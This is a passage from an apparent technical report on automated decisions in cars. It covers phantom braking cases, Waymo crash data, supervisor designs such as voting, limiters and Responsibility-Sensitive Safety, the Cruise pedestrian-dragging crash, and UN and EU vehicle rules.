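Car makers have used this argument against a stricter US rule for emergency braking, saying it will cause more false activations, commonly called phantom braking (Automotive News, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*, 2024). Greg Brannon of the motoring organisation AAA replied that consumers will have to accept "a new technology that is not perfect" and that car makers will have to push a little further.

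False activations are a real problem, as the US cases in the table show. The reports and crashes listed there are mostly allegations, though, and the Tesla case concerns cruise control and Autopilot rather than emergency braking.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
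| Honda CR-V and Accord, up to 2022 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis opened in April 2024 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis opened in December 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened in January 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |

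NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) describes all 2,876 reports in the larger Honda case as consumer complaints, but NHTSA itself had received 1,294, so the total evidently includes reports from Honda. The figures for the other Honda models come from NHTSA's opening document, and those for the Atlas come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). In *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), the complaints site CarComplaints lists both cases as pending with no recall. The number of Hyundai vehicles comes from NHTSA (2026), and the reports come from Consumer Reports (2026), which adds that another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind in all four crashes.

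The crash rate ranges from about 1 in 61 reports for the CR-V and Accord to 1 in 94 for the Hyundais and zero for the Teslas. By the rule of three, zero crashes in 25,900 reports suggests a risk below about 1 in 8,600 per report, if the reports are representative. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, a deceleration of 0.15 g to 0.9 g, and drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case partly because the cars behind did not come close enough for a collision. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

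These ratios are hard to compare directly because owners are more likely to report a false activation that ended in a crash than one that did not. The true risk per event is therefore probably lower than 1 in 61. The causes identified so far are cautious tuning and perhaps a change of sensors, so the cases are evidence more about automatic braking in general than about learned models.

False activations also have to be weighed against the crashes that braking prevents. Suppose 1 in 200 cars without emergency braking hits the car in front each year, and emergency braking halves this, as the PARTS data suggest. In a fleet of 3 million cars, like the Honda one, it would prevent 7,500 crashes a year. The 47 alleged crashes accumulated over several years. Even if owners had reported only 1 in 100 of the crashes that false braking caused, the total would be 4,700, fewer than the system would prevent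 in one year.

This comparison also explains why manufacturers accept some false activations. If hitting a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as the average false activation, braking does less expected harm than waiting whenever the chance of a real pedestrian exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that threshold, the system could brake wrongly up to 50 times for each real pedestrian, and drivers would switch it off and lose its protection. Uber made the opposite choice in Tempe, where it delayed braking by a second to avoid false alarms.

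The comparison does not fully answer the objection that the driver behind bears a risk so that somebody else is safer. Most people accept this when a human driver brakes for a child's ball. But the risk to the driver behind is a good reason to make false activations as mild and short as possible, even when the system clearly does more good than harm overall.

### What restriction would cost

The main counter-argument is that keeping AI out of automated decisions would lead to avoidable deaths. The best-documented case is rear-end crashes, where cars that only warn the driver prevent far fewer crashes than cars that also brake. The US Congress accepted this reasoning in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), Congress told the regulator to require cars that alert the driver and then brake "if the driver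 fails to do so".

Driverless taxis go much further, because software makes every driving decision and no one in the car can veto it. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, using data to the end of January 2025. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's taxis than for human drivers.

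These large differences are hard to reconcile with the view that software must never decide, but the comparison has limits. The researchers work for Waymo, although the crash reports come from a public NHTSA database. The human benchmark includes old cars without emergency braking, so the results don't show how Waymo's taxis would do against attentive drivers in new cars. The taxis drove in a few cities with mostly mild weather, and the company chose where and when they operated.

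The study also covers too few miles to support conclusions about deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and the study covers less than a quarter of that.

The results also don't transfer easily to an ordinary car. Waymo's taxis carry several kinds of sensor, including lidar, and operate only in areas the company has prepared for. A cheap car with one camera may use similar learning methods and still make far more mistakes. The study supports the claim that AI can make safety-relevant decisions well under tightly restricted conditions, but it doesn't justify letting any AI make them in any car.

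The counter-argument is weaker for new functions, because it is based on the harm of removing a system that already works. A manufacturer deciding whether to release a new function does not yet know how many lives it will save. If the function would prevent 100 deaths a year, delaying it for a year of extra testing would lose 100 lives. But if it has an undiscovered flaw that would cause 300 deaths before anyone fixed it, the same year of testing would save more lives than it lost. The lives lost through restriction are a strong reason to keep proven emergency braking, but a weaker reason to hurry the release of a new function.

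### Automation, learned models or any use of AI

The arguments differ in which systems they apply to. The table shows how each one applies to automatic braking with hand-written software, automatic braking with a learned detector, and a collision warning that uses the same detector.

| Argument | Hand-written braking | Learned braking | Learned warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
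| Mistakes too rare to measure | Partly, since rigorous development also counts as evidence | Yes | Partly, since mistakes do less harm |
| Changed conditions | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No explanation | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Braking for nothing | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

The missing specification is a problem with the task of recognising pedestrians. Warnings depend on that task too, so anyone who considers the problem a decisive objection to automated action should also object to warnings. Unexplained outputs are mainly a problem of learned models, and they affect advice at least as much as action, because a driver who hears a beep has about a second to decide whether to believe it and gets no explanation.

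The best argument for the rule that AI may advise but not act is that a system that acts can brake unnecessarily, but this is also true of hand-written software. The arguments specific to AI give the rule little support because none of them clearly distinguishes acting from advising.

The arguments are stronger together. Problems with specifications, testing and changing conditions leave engineers unsure how often a detector is wrong, and each error does more harm if it causes hard braking. Suppose the engineers know only that false detections occur between once in 1,000 hours and once in 100,000 hours. Even at the higher rate, a driver who spends 300 hours a year on the road would get a false warning about once every three years, which hardly matters.

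If the detector controls full braking in a million such cars, the same range means between 3,000 and 300,000 false activations a year. At the Honda ratio of one crash in about 60, which is probably too high, there would be between 50 and 5,000 crashes a year. Emergency braking is clearly worth having at the lower end, but at the upper end the crashes would cancel out much or all of its benefit. The engineers must either narrow that range or make each false activation less harmful before they connect the detector to the brakes.

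## Letting AI act within fixed limits

Engineers can limit the harm from a learned detector's mistakes even if they don't know exactly how often it is wrong. They can add a supervisor, a technical function that checks, limits or replaces the AI's output while the vehicle runs. The AI still acts without a person's approval, but only within the range the supervisor allows. TR 5469 describes three such designs: a switch to a conventional backup, several models that vote, and limits on the output. According to the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, one of these can be enough, and engineers can also combine them.

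### Switching to a conventional backup

A monitor can check the learned model's inputs, outputs, or internal signals, such as how strongly its artificial neurons respond. If the monitor detects a problem, the car either switches to a simpler backup controller that works without AI or turns the function off.

An AI system's output is easier to check than its input, because engineers can write down some limits on the output in advance. For example, no path may require more grip than the tyres have. The input is difficult to check because a simple range check accepts a photo of an overturned lorry, in which every pixel has a normal brightness, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

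The switch also has to happen early enough for the backup to work. A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching take 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 metres, so an obstacle must be at least 31 metres away when the problem arises. If it is only 20 metres away, the car hits it at 48 km/h even if the monitor detects the failure correctly.

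Switching off a faulty system is a poor backup in a car without an attentive driver. If automatic emergency braking fails, a driver can still press the brake pedal, but if a driverless car loses its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, nobody is there to steer. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* presents a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with four subsystems: one to drive, one to monitor, one to take over, and a selector that determines which output the car uses. The selector needs as much care as the others, because a fault in it can send the wrong output to the car even when the other three work.

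### Voting between models

In a voting design, several models assess the same scene and the car follows the majority. This suits emergency braking, which is a yes-or-no decision. Letting any one of three sensors trigger the brakes would be simpler, but it makes unnecessary braking three times as likely, according to *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, a Driving Vision News report on a 2025 talk by Amnon Shashua. Shashua heads Mobileye, which makes chips and software for driver assistance and automated driving.

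Voting is harder when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a box lies in the lane. One planner steers left around it, the second steers right and the third brakes. There is no majority, and averaging left and right would take the car straight into the box.

Mobileye's solution has three parts. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks only whether that path is acceptable, and a fallback system supplies another path to use if the guardian rejects the first. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In an example from Mobileye, the camera is the primary system, radar is the guardian and lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar give different results on whether to brake, the lidar result decides.

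Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each part fails with a probability of at most ε, independently of the others, the error of the whole is of order ε². The car follows a wrong path in three cases:

- The primary system is wrong and the guardian accepts its path.
- The primary system is wrong, the guardian rejects its path, and the fallback is wrong too.
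- The primary system is right, but the guardian rejects its path and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures, so the total is about 3ε². If each part is wrong in 1 in 1,000 situations, the combination is wrong in about 3 in a million.

This figure depends on independence. One technique in TR 5469 repeats the same computation three times and votes on the results. That catches a brief hardware fault, but a network that mistakes a shadow for a car will make the same mistake all three times.

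Feeding every sensor into a single network may not help either. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz construct a mathematical example with two sensors that are easy to interpret and one that is hard. A single network trained on all three stalls for a long time at an error of ε, while separate models for each sensor, combined by majority vote, soon reach an error on the order of ε². The example is artificial and favours the design their company sells, but it shows that adding a sensor to a network doesn't automatically add protection.

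### Limits on steering and braking force

A limiter, like the 0.2 g brake limiter described earlier, replaces any command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value, so it doesn't have to detect that the AI is wrong. TR 5469 mentions the name "safety cage" for this design and warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

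A steering limit strict enough to contain a software error can also restrict normal driving. Suppose a limiter allows a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If the software steers when it shouldn't, the car moves about 0.6 metres sideways in the 1.5 seconds the driver needs to react. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane, so it stays in its lane. But at 100 km/h, the same limit lets the car follow only bends with a radius of more than 1.5 km.

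A bend with a radius of 500 metres requires a lateral acceleration of about 1.5 m/s². If engineers raise the limit to that value, a steering error on a straight road moves the car 1.7 metres before the driver reacts, well into the next lane. They could allow more force only in bends, but then the limiter would need a map or a camera to locate the bends, and would no longer be a simple comparison of two numbers.

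For emergency braking, engineers can limit the duration instead of the force. For example, the limiter could allow full braking for 0.6 seconds when only the camera detects an obstacle, and for longer only if the radar detects it too. At 8 m/s², a false activation then slows the car by 17 km/h. When the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, they are closing in at 17 km/h, compared with 43 km/h if the braking had continued.

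If the radar confirms a real pedestrian in time, the limit does no harm. But if the radar misses a pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the limit ends the braking early and the car hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h. Without the limit, the car would have stopped after 12 metres.

Even if every command stays within its limits, a car can accelerate gently towards a stationary queue until it is too late to stop. TR 5469 therefore describes limits that depend on the car's current state and keep it in situations from which it can still avoid harm. For a car following another, this means keeping a sufficient distance.

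### Calculating a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this idea into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by others can't prevent them from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes one. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and the minimum distance for this is

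d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + ρ·a)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

Here v is the speed of the following car, w the speed of the car in front, and ρ the follower's response time. In the worst case the rule covers, the car in front brakes at rate c, while the follower accelerates at rate a for the whole response time and then brakes at rate b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s²:

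- During the response time, the follower travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The car in front stops within 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below this distance, the following car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than c or drive backwards. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, so the supervisor can stay small.

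*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later attempt to formally verify and test the rules, contains proofs for two cars driving in the same direction and for two driving towards each other. It treats these situations separately and assumes that a car stops completely before it changes direction. The proofs are strong evidence that the rules are sound, but they don't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance.

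### A QM planner beside an ASIL D supervisor

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. Engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements, with one ASIL C and one ASIL A element, or with one ASIL D and one QM element. The two elements must be independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone.

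The last combination is attractive for AI. A learned planner chooses the path and speed, and a small conventional program calculates the safe distance and brakes if the planner doesn't keep it. If the program can enforce that distance whatever the planner does, the program can carry the ASIL D requirement, and engineers can develop the planner under ordinary quality management.

Independence is stricter than freedom from interference, which keeps a voice assistant's faults from affecting the brakes. Independence also requires that no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply or camera, can disable both elements.

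Suppose a small car 1.6 metres wide is driving 30 metres ahead. The camera software misclassifies it as a lorry 2.4 metres wide. Because the software estimates distance from how wide the vehicle appears in the image, it reports 45 metres, and the planner does not slow down. The supervisor compares 45 metres with the required 40.4 and accepts the planner's speed. Its calculation is correct, but the real gap is more than 10 metres too short. If the car in front now brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does only what the rules require, the follower hits it at 33 km/h or more.

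If the camera software misses the car in front altogether, the supervisor has no distance to check. In that case the supervisor's ASIL D rating is misleading, because the rating has to cover the distance measurement too. If a learned detector supplies that measurement, engineers have only moved the hard problem from the planner to the detector.

A radar that measures the distance separately would reveal the error. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the hands-off steering feature discussed earlier, whose camera software can wrongly judge a road to be suitable. They require the car to confirm that judgment with a different kind of sensing.

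Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make testing practical by assuming that sensing systems fail independently. Their target is one fatality in 10⁹ hours of driving, and they say about 10⁵ hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic works for two systems that each fail dangerously once in about 30,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that failure rate takes roughly 10⁵ hours, and if the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁹. But if just 1 in 1,000 of one system's failures also affects the other, joint failures occur about 30 times more often than the target allows. The same 10⁵ hours would contain about three failures of each system, far too few to rule out shared failures at that rate.

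### Missed dangers and unnecessary braking

Changing the assumptions in the distance formula makes the supervisor more or less cautious. The table shows the minimum distance when both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 40 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 65 m |
| The follower brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 13 m |

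When another car moves into the lane 25 metres ahead at the same speed, as often happens in busy traffic, the gap is too short under the assumptions in the first row. Even if the follower holds its speed during the response time, it must then brake at 4 m/s² for about 0.7 seconds, slowing from 72 to 62 km/h. This braking is uncomfortable for the passengers and unpleasant for the driver behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, says that the responses they prescribe can be "quite harsh" in terms of comfort or fuel use.

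Under the assumptions in the last row, a gap of 25 metres is more than enough, so the car doesn't brake. But a car with worn tyres may brake at only 6 m/s², and would then need a gap of 22 metres. A supervisor that assumes 8 m/s² would let it follow 9 metres too closely.

No setting avoids both problems. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. An automated car could drive slowly enough to stop for any child who might dash out, but it would block the street, and human drivers don't drive that slowly either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these values determine how much risk other people have to accept. That seems right, because a manufacturer has a commercial interest in a car that rarely brakes without an obvious reason.

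### Safety layers in production cars

Several companies now combine a learned driving model with a separate safety layer. They differ in how much of that layer is learned and how clearly they describe its independence from the driving model.

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI model does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and keeps the car within set limits. The system is Level 2, so the driver is a further safeguard. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same two kinds of software running in parallel in the new S-Class, which is meant to operate without a driver in future Level 4 taxis. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed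 a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, which presumably selects whether the car follows the AI model or the classical stack. NVIDIA's announcement for the CLA doesn't specify whether the two use the same camera data, so it is unclear whether one camera error could cause errors in both.

Waymo's safety layer is itself partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said the company doesn't rely on a single end-to-end model because even the best models "still hallucinate" (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)).

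TR 5469 allows a monitor that uses AI, but engineers then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model in which one component, the World Decoder, generates both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo built the software in its cars to mirror this structure. If the safety layer depends heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder could produce a bad path and also make it look acceptable. However, the model also outputs a list of objects that the safety layer can check a path against.

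Mobileye keeps more of its safety layer free of learning. In its *Compound AI* (2025), RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". The company also splits perception into two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes each as building its own model of the surroundings, so an error in the camera's model doesn't automatically enter the other. Mobileye also has an end-to-end network that outputs driving commands, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe it as an additional, less reliable component.

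Waymo and Mobileye both keep slow reasoning separate from quick decisions. Waymo uses a model that combines images and language for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a free lane, but considers it too slow for real-time control. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a similar layer above the software that makes immediate safety decisions.

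Independent evidence about the safety layers themselves is scarce. The CLA has a five-star Euro NCAP rating, which NVIDIA attributes partly to the car's active safety features. Waymo's low crash rates, described in the previous section, are better evidence because no driver was there to correct mistakes. But both results concern the complete car. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Waymo's two posts report how often the safety layer intervenes, how often it intervenes wrongly, or how many bad paths it accepts.

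An outside laboratory could measure this by replaying recorded drives with planted errors. It would need to corrupt the planned path in some runs and the sensor data in others. A layer that catches every bad path in the first group may catch very few in the second, for the reason the camera example shows.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A supervisor that rejects the AI's plan must replace it, usually with a safe state such as a controlled stop. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi subsidiary, had designed its cars to reduce risk after a collision, often by pulling over out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, this manoeuvre seriously injured a woman.

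In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed a crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit a woman in the next lane and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, about 6.6 metres ahead of it. The taxi could have avoided her by braking at once, but it sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her.

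A twentieth of a second later, the vehicle began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h and stopped with a wheel on her leg, but she survived.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that a collision detection subsystem decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified this collision as a side impact and instructed the car to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over had little benefit.

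The subsystem met the test for making an automated decision, because a single wrong classification was enough to set the car moving without anyone's approval. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

The industry calls the stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal. The investigation found no hardware or software failure, so this was a weakness in the design rather than a fault.

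The limits described above would not have prevented the dragging. A car that pulls away gently and stays below 12 km/h doesn't exceed any reasonable limit on force, and a rule about following distance doesn't apply to a person underneath the car. A much simpler check, which compared the wheels' rotation with the car's movement, did help. One front wheel was spinning because the woman's body held the car back. The software registered the mismatch, switched to a restricted mode and slowed the car to a stop. It never recognised a person, but without this reaction the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

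Cruise recalled all 950 driverless systems with this software and developed an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. It updated its supervised test cars first and said it would update its driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years.

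*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a more general rule: after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. The Cruise taxi had the information to apply this rule. It still correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her, and a camera showed her legs the whole time she was under the car. A conventional program could have detected that a tracked person had disappeared right in front of the car just before an impact, and kept the car still.

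After a collision, however, moving the car is sometimes safer than keeping it still. Suppose, using invented figures, that after a collision with a pedestrian in town, someone is trapped under the car in 1 of 20 cases, and a car that waits 30 seconds for an operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious rear-end crash. Waiting is clearly better. After a car has scraped a barrier on an unlit motorway, the chance that someone is underneath may be 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a serious rear-end crash during the same wait 1 in 500. In that case, the car should move to the hard shoulder. Engineers need to estimate both risks for each kind of road before they can call either response a safe state.

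## What regulators allow and require

Engineers estimate whether a damaged car should stay put or pull over, and regulators decide how far to trust that estimate. Most vehicle rules describe what a function must do, such as how early the car must brake or how hard it may steer, and seldom distinguish between AI and other software. For example, when a test driver steers a car towards a dummy pedestrian, the car must stop before hitting it, regardless of whether the braking function uses a neural network or hand-written code.

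In the EU and many other countries, an authority approves each new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars without prior approval, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. Many of the technical requirements come from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. A UN regulation sets the conditions for approving a function, and each country decides whether cars must have that function.

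### Emergency braking and speed assistance

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires automatic emergency braking in every new car. The system has had to respond to vehicles ahead since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The driver must be able to override it and can switch it off, but it comes back on when the car next starts.

Under the technical requirements in UN Regulation 152, manufacturers must design emergency braking systems to avoid braking where a driver would see no danger, but the regulation sets no maximum rate of false activations. Its pedestrian tests take place in daylight. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers from the UN's vehicle regulation forum, experts meeting in Tokyo in November 2026 made night tests with pedestrians a priority. They plan a new version of the regulation for September 2028, with transition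 periods until 2030 or 2031.

The US rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is stricter. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also pass two tests for false activation, driving over a steel plate and between two parked cars. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking, close to the 0.2 g of the limiter described earlier. Passing two tests is weak evidence of how often a camera will mistake a shadow for a car, so most of the evidence on false activations will still come from complaints after sale.

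Under the 2024 text of the rule, manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the car makers' trade association asked a federal court to overturn the rule.

EU law lets manufacturers choose whether speed assistance advises the driver or acts. Since July 2024, all new cars must respond when the driver exceeds the speed limit, either with a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in speed. The driver can override all four. A misread 30 km/h sign on a motorway therefore makes one approved car beep and another slow down.

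### Steering while the driver stays responsible

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, lets lane-keeping systems steer without the driver's approval but limits how strongly. In cars, the sideways acceleration may not exceed 3 m/s² and may build up no faster than 5 m/s³. The driver must be able to override the system's steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag.

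These limits alone don't contain an error. If the system steers towards the next lane as sharply as the limits allow, the car moves about 2.2 metres sideways in the 1.5 seconds a driver needs to react, which is more than the 0.85 metres it had to spare in the earlier example. The regulation relies on the driver already holding the wheel, yet it allows quite long lapses. A driver who lets go gets a visual warning after at most 15 seconds and an audible one after 30. The system may then stay on for another 30 seconds, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 1.7 km since the driver let go.

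UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises (SAE Level 2). It puts more weight on where the driver is looking, and the system must ask for attention within five seconds of the driver looking away from the road. That is still far longer than the 1.4 seconds the driver in the earlier example had to realise that the car would not brake for a stopped vehicle.

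If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the system must stop the car. The software that assesses the driver's gaze is often a learned model. Its output is advisory when it triggers a warning to look up, but becomes an automated decision when it causes the car to stop.

### Warnings that the law requires

Some rules require a car only to advise the driver. In the EU, every new car since July 2024 must warn a drowsy driver, and every new car since July 2026 must warn a distracted one. The distraction rule covers drivers who look down, for instance at a phone. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn them after 3.5 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres in that time.

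The UN forum took up similar rules for other countries in March 2026, as draft Regulations 182 (drowsiness) and 183 (distraction). *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* committed the EU to vote for both.

Advice suits drowsiness detection because a camera system can misclassify a driver in sunglasses as asleep, and a false warning does little harm. But a warning may fail to wake an exhausted driver, so the rules on drowsiness warnings complement compulsory emergency braking and can't replace it.

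### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for self-driving cars. It adopted the same requirements as two regulations because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) adds that neither regulation covers assisted driving.

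Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The global version already exists as a text, but each country has to put it into national law through its own procedure, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

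The rules contain few fixed tests. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which documents responsibilities and procedures for the whole life of the product. It must test in simulation, on a track and on public roads, equip the car to store safety-relevant data, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. Most importantly, it must present a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

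With the earlier three-sensor estimate, a small part of such a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The car misses no more than 1 in 90,000 pedestrians in its path.
- **Argument:** It brakes if two of three sensors detect the pedestrian, and the sensors fail independently.
- **Evidence:** Each sensor's miss rate on recorded drives, and a separate study of heavy rain, glare and other conditions that could affect several sensors at once.

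A good assessor would spend most of the time on the second half of the argument, since the figure depends on it. A fixed track test would not cover that part, but it produces the same result everywhere, while two assessors can disagree about whether a study of rain and glare is thorough enough.

The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. How strict this standard is depends on how that driver is defined. An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver for situations such as another car cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 0.774 g.

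With the pedestrian 25 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the model driver hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up pressure. Without the 0.4 seconds, the driver stops about 2 metres short. A system that only matched the model could therefore meet the benchmark and still hit a pedestrian whom a faster system would have avoided hitting.

### What the UN rules say about AI

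The lawyer Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the new rules technology-neutral. The one clear exception is that an automated driving system cannot rely on "self-modifying, real-time learning systems", according to the law firm Bennett Jones in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. This rule still allows manufacturer updates, as does the similar restriction in TR 5469.

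Neutrality is harder to maintain for end-to-end driving models. In October 2026 Japan asked the forum's experts to consider special requirements for them. It was concerned that outsiders can't see how the model reaches a decision, that engineers struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan also listed benefits, including less dependence on detailed maps. It proposed identifying the issues first and discussing amendments later, so manufacturers will probably seek their first approvals under rules that treat an end-to-end model like any other software.

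Within months of the vote, the UK found other gaps in Regulation 185. Some requirements had no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). The UK also raised open questions about what a car should do after it has stopped itself, for example after a collision like the Cruise taxi's.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road safety group, want clearer rules for handing control back to a person. Under their proposals, the user would have to be able to reach the controls and respond appropriately, or the car would stop itself. The car could then no longer hand over to somebody who has only touched the wheel. The experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

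Monitoring after sale needs warning signs other than crashes, which are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. The European Commission tested two such signs on recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both signals are useful, but automated cars may crash for different reasons than people do. For example, a car can hit a vehicle it failed to detect, and its own records would show nothing unusual until the impact if it kept a proper distance from the vehicles it did detect.

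### The UN's guidance on AI in vehicles

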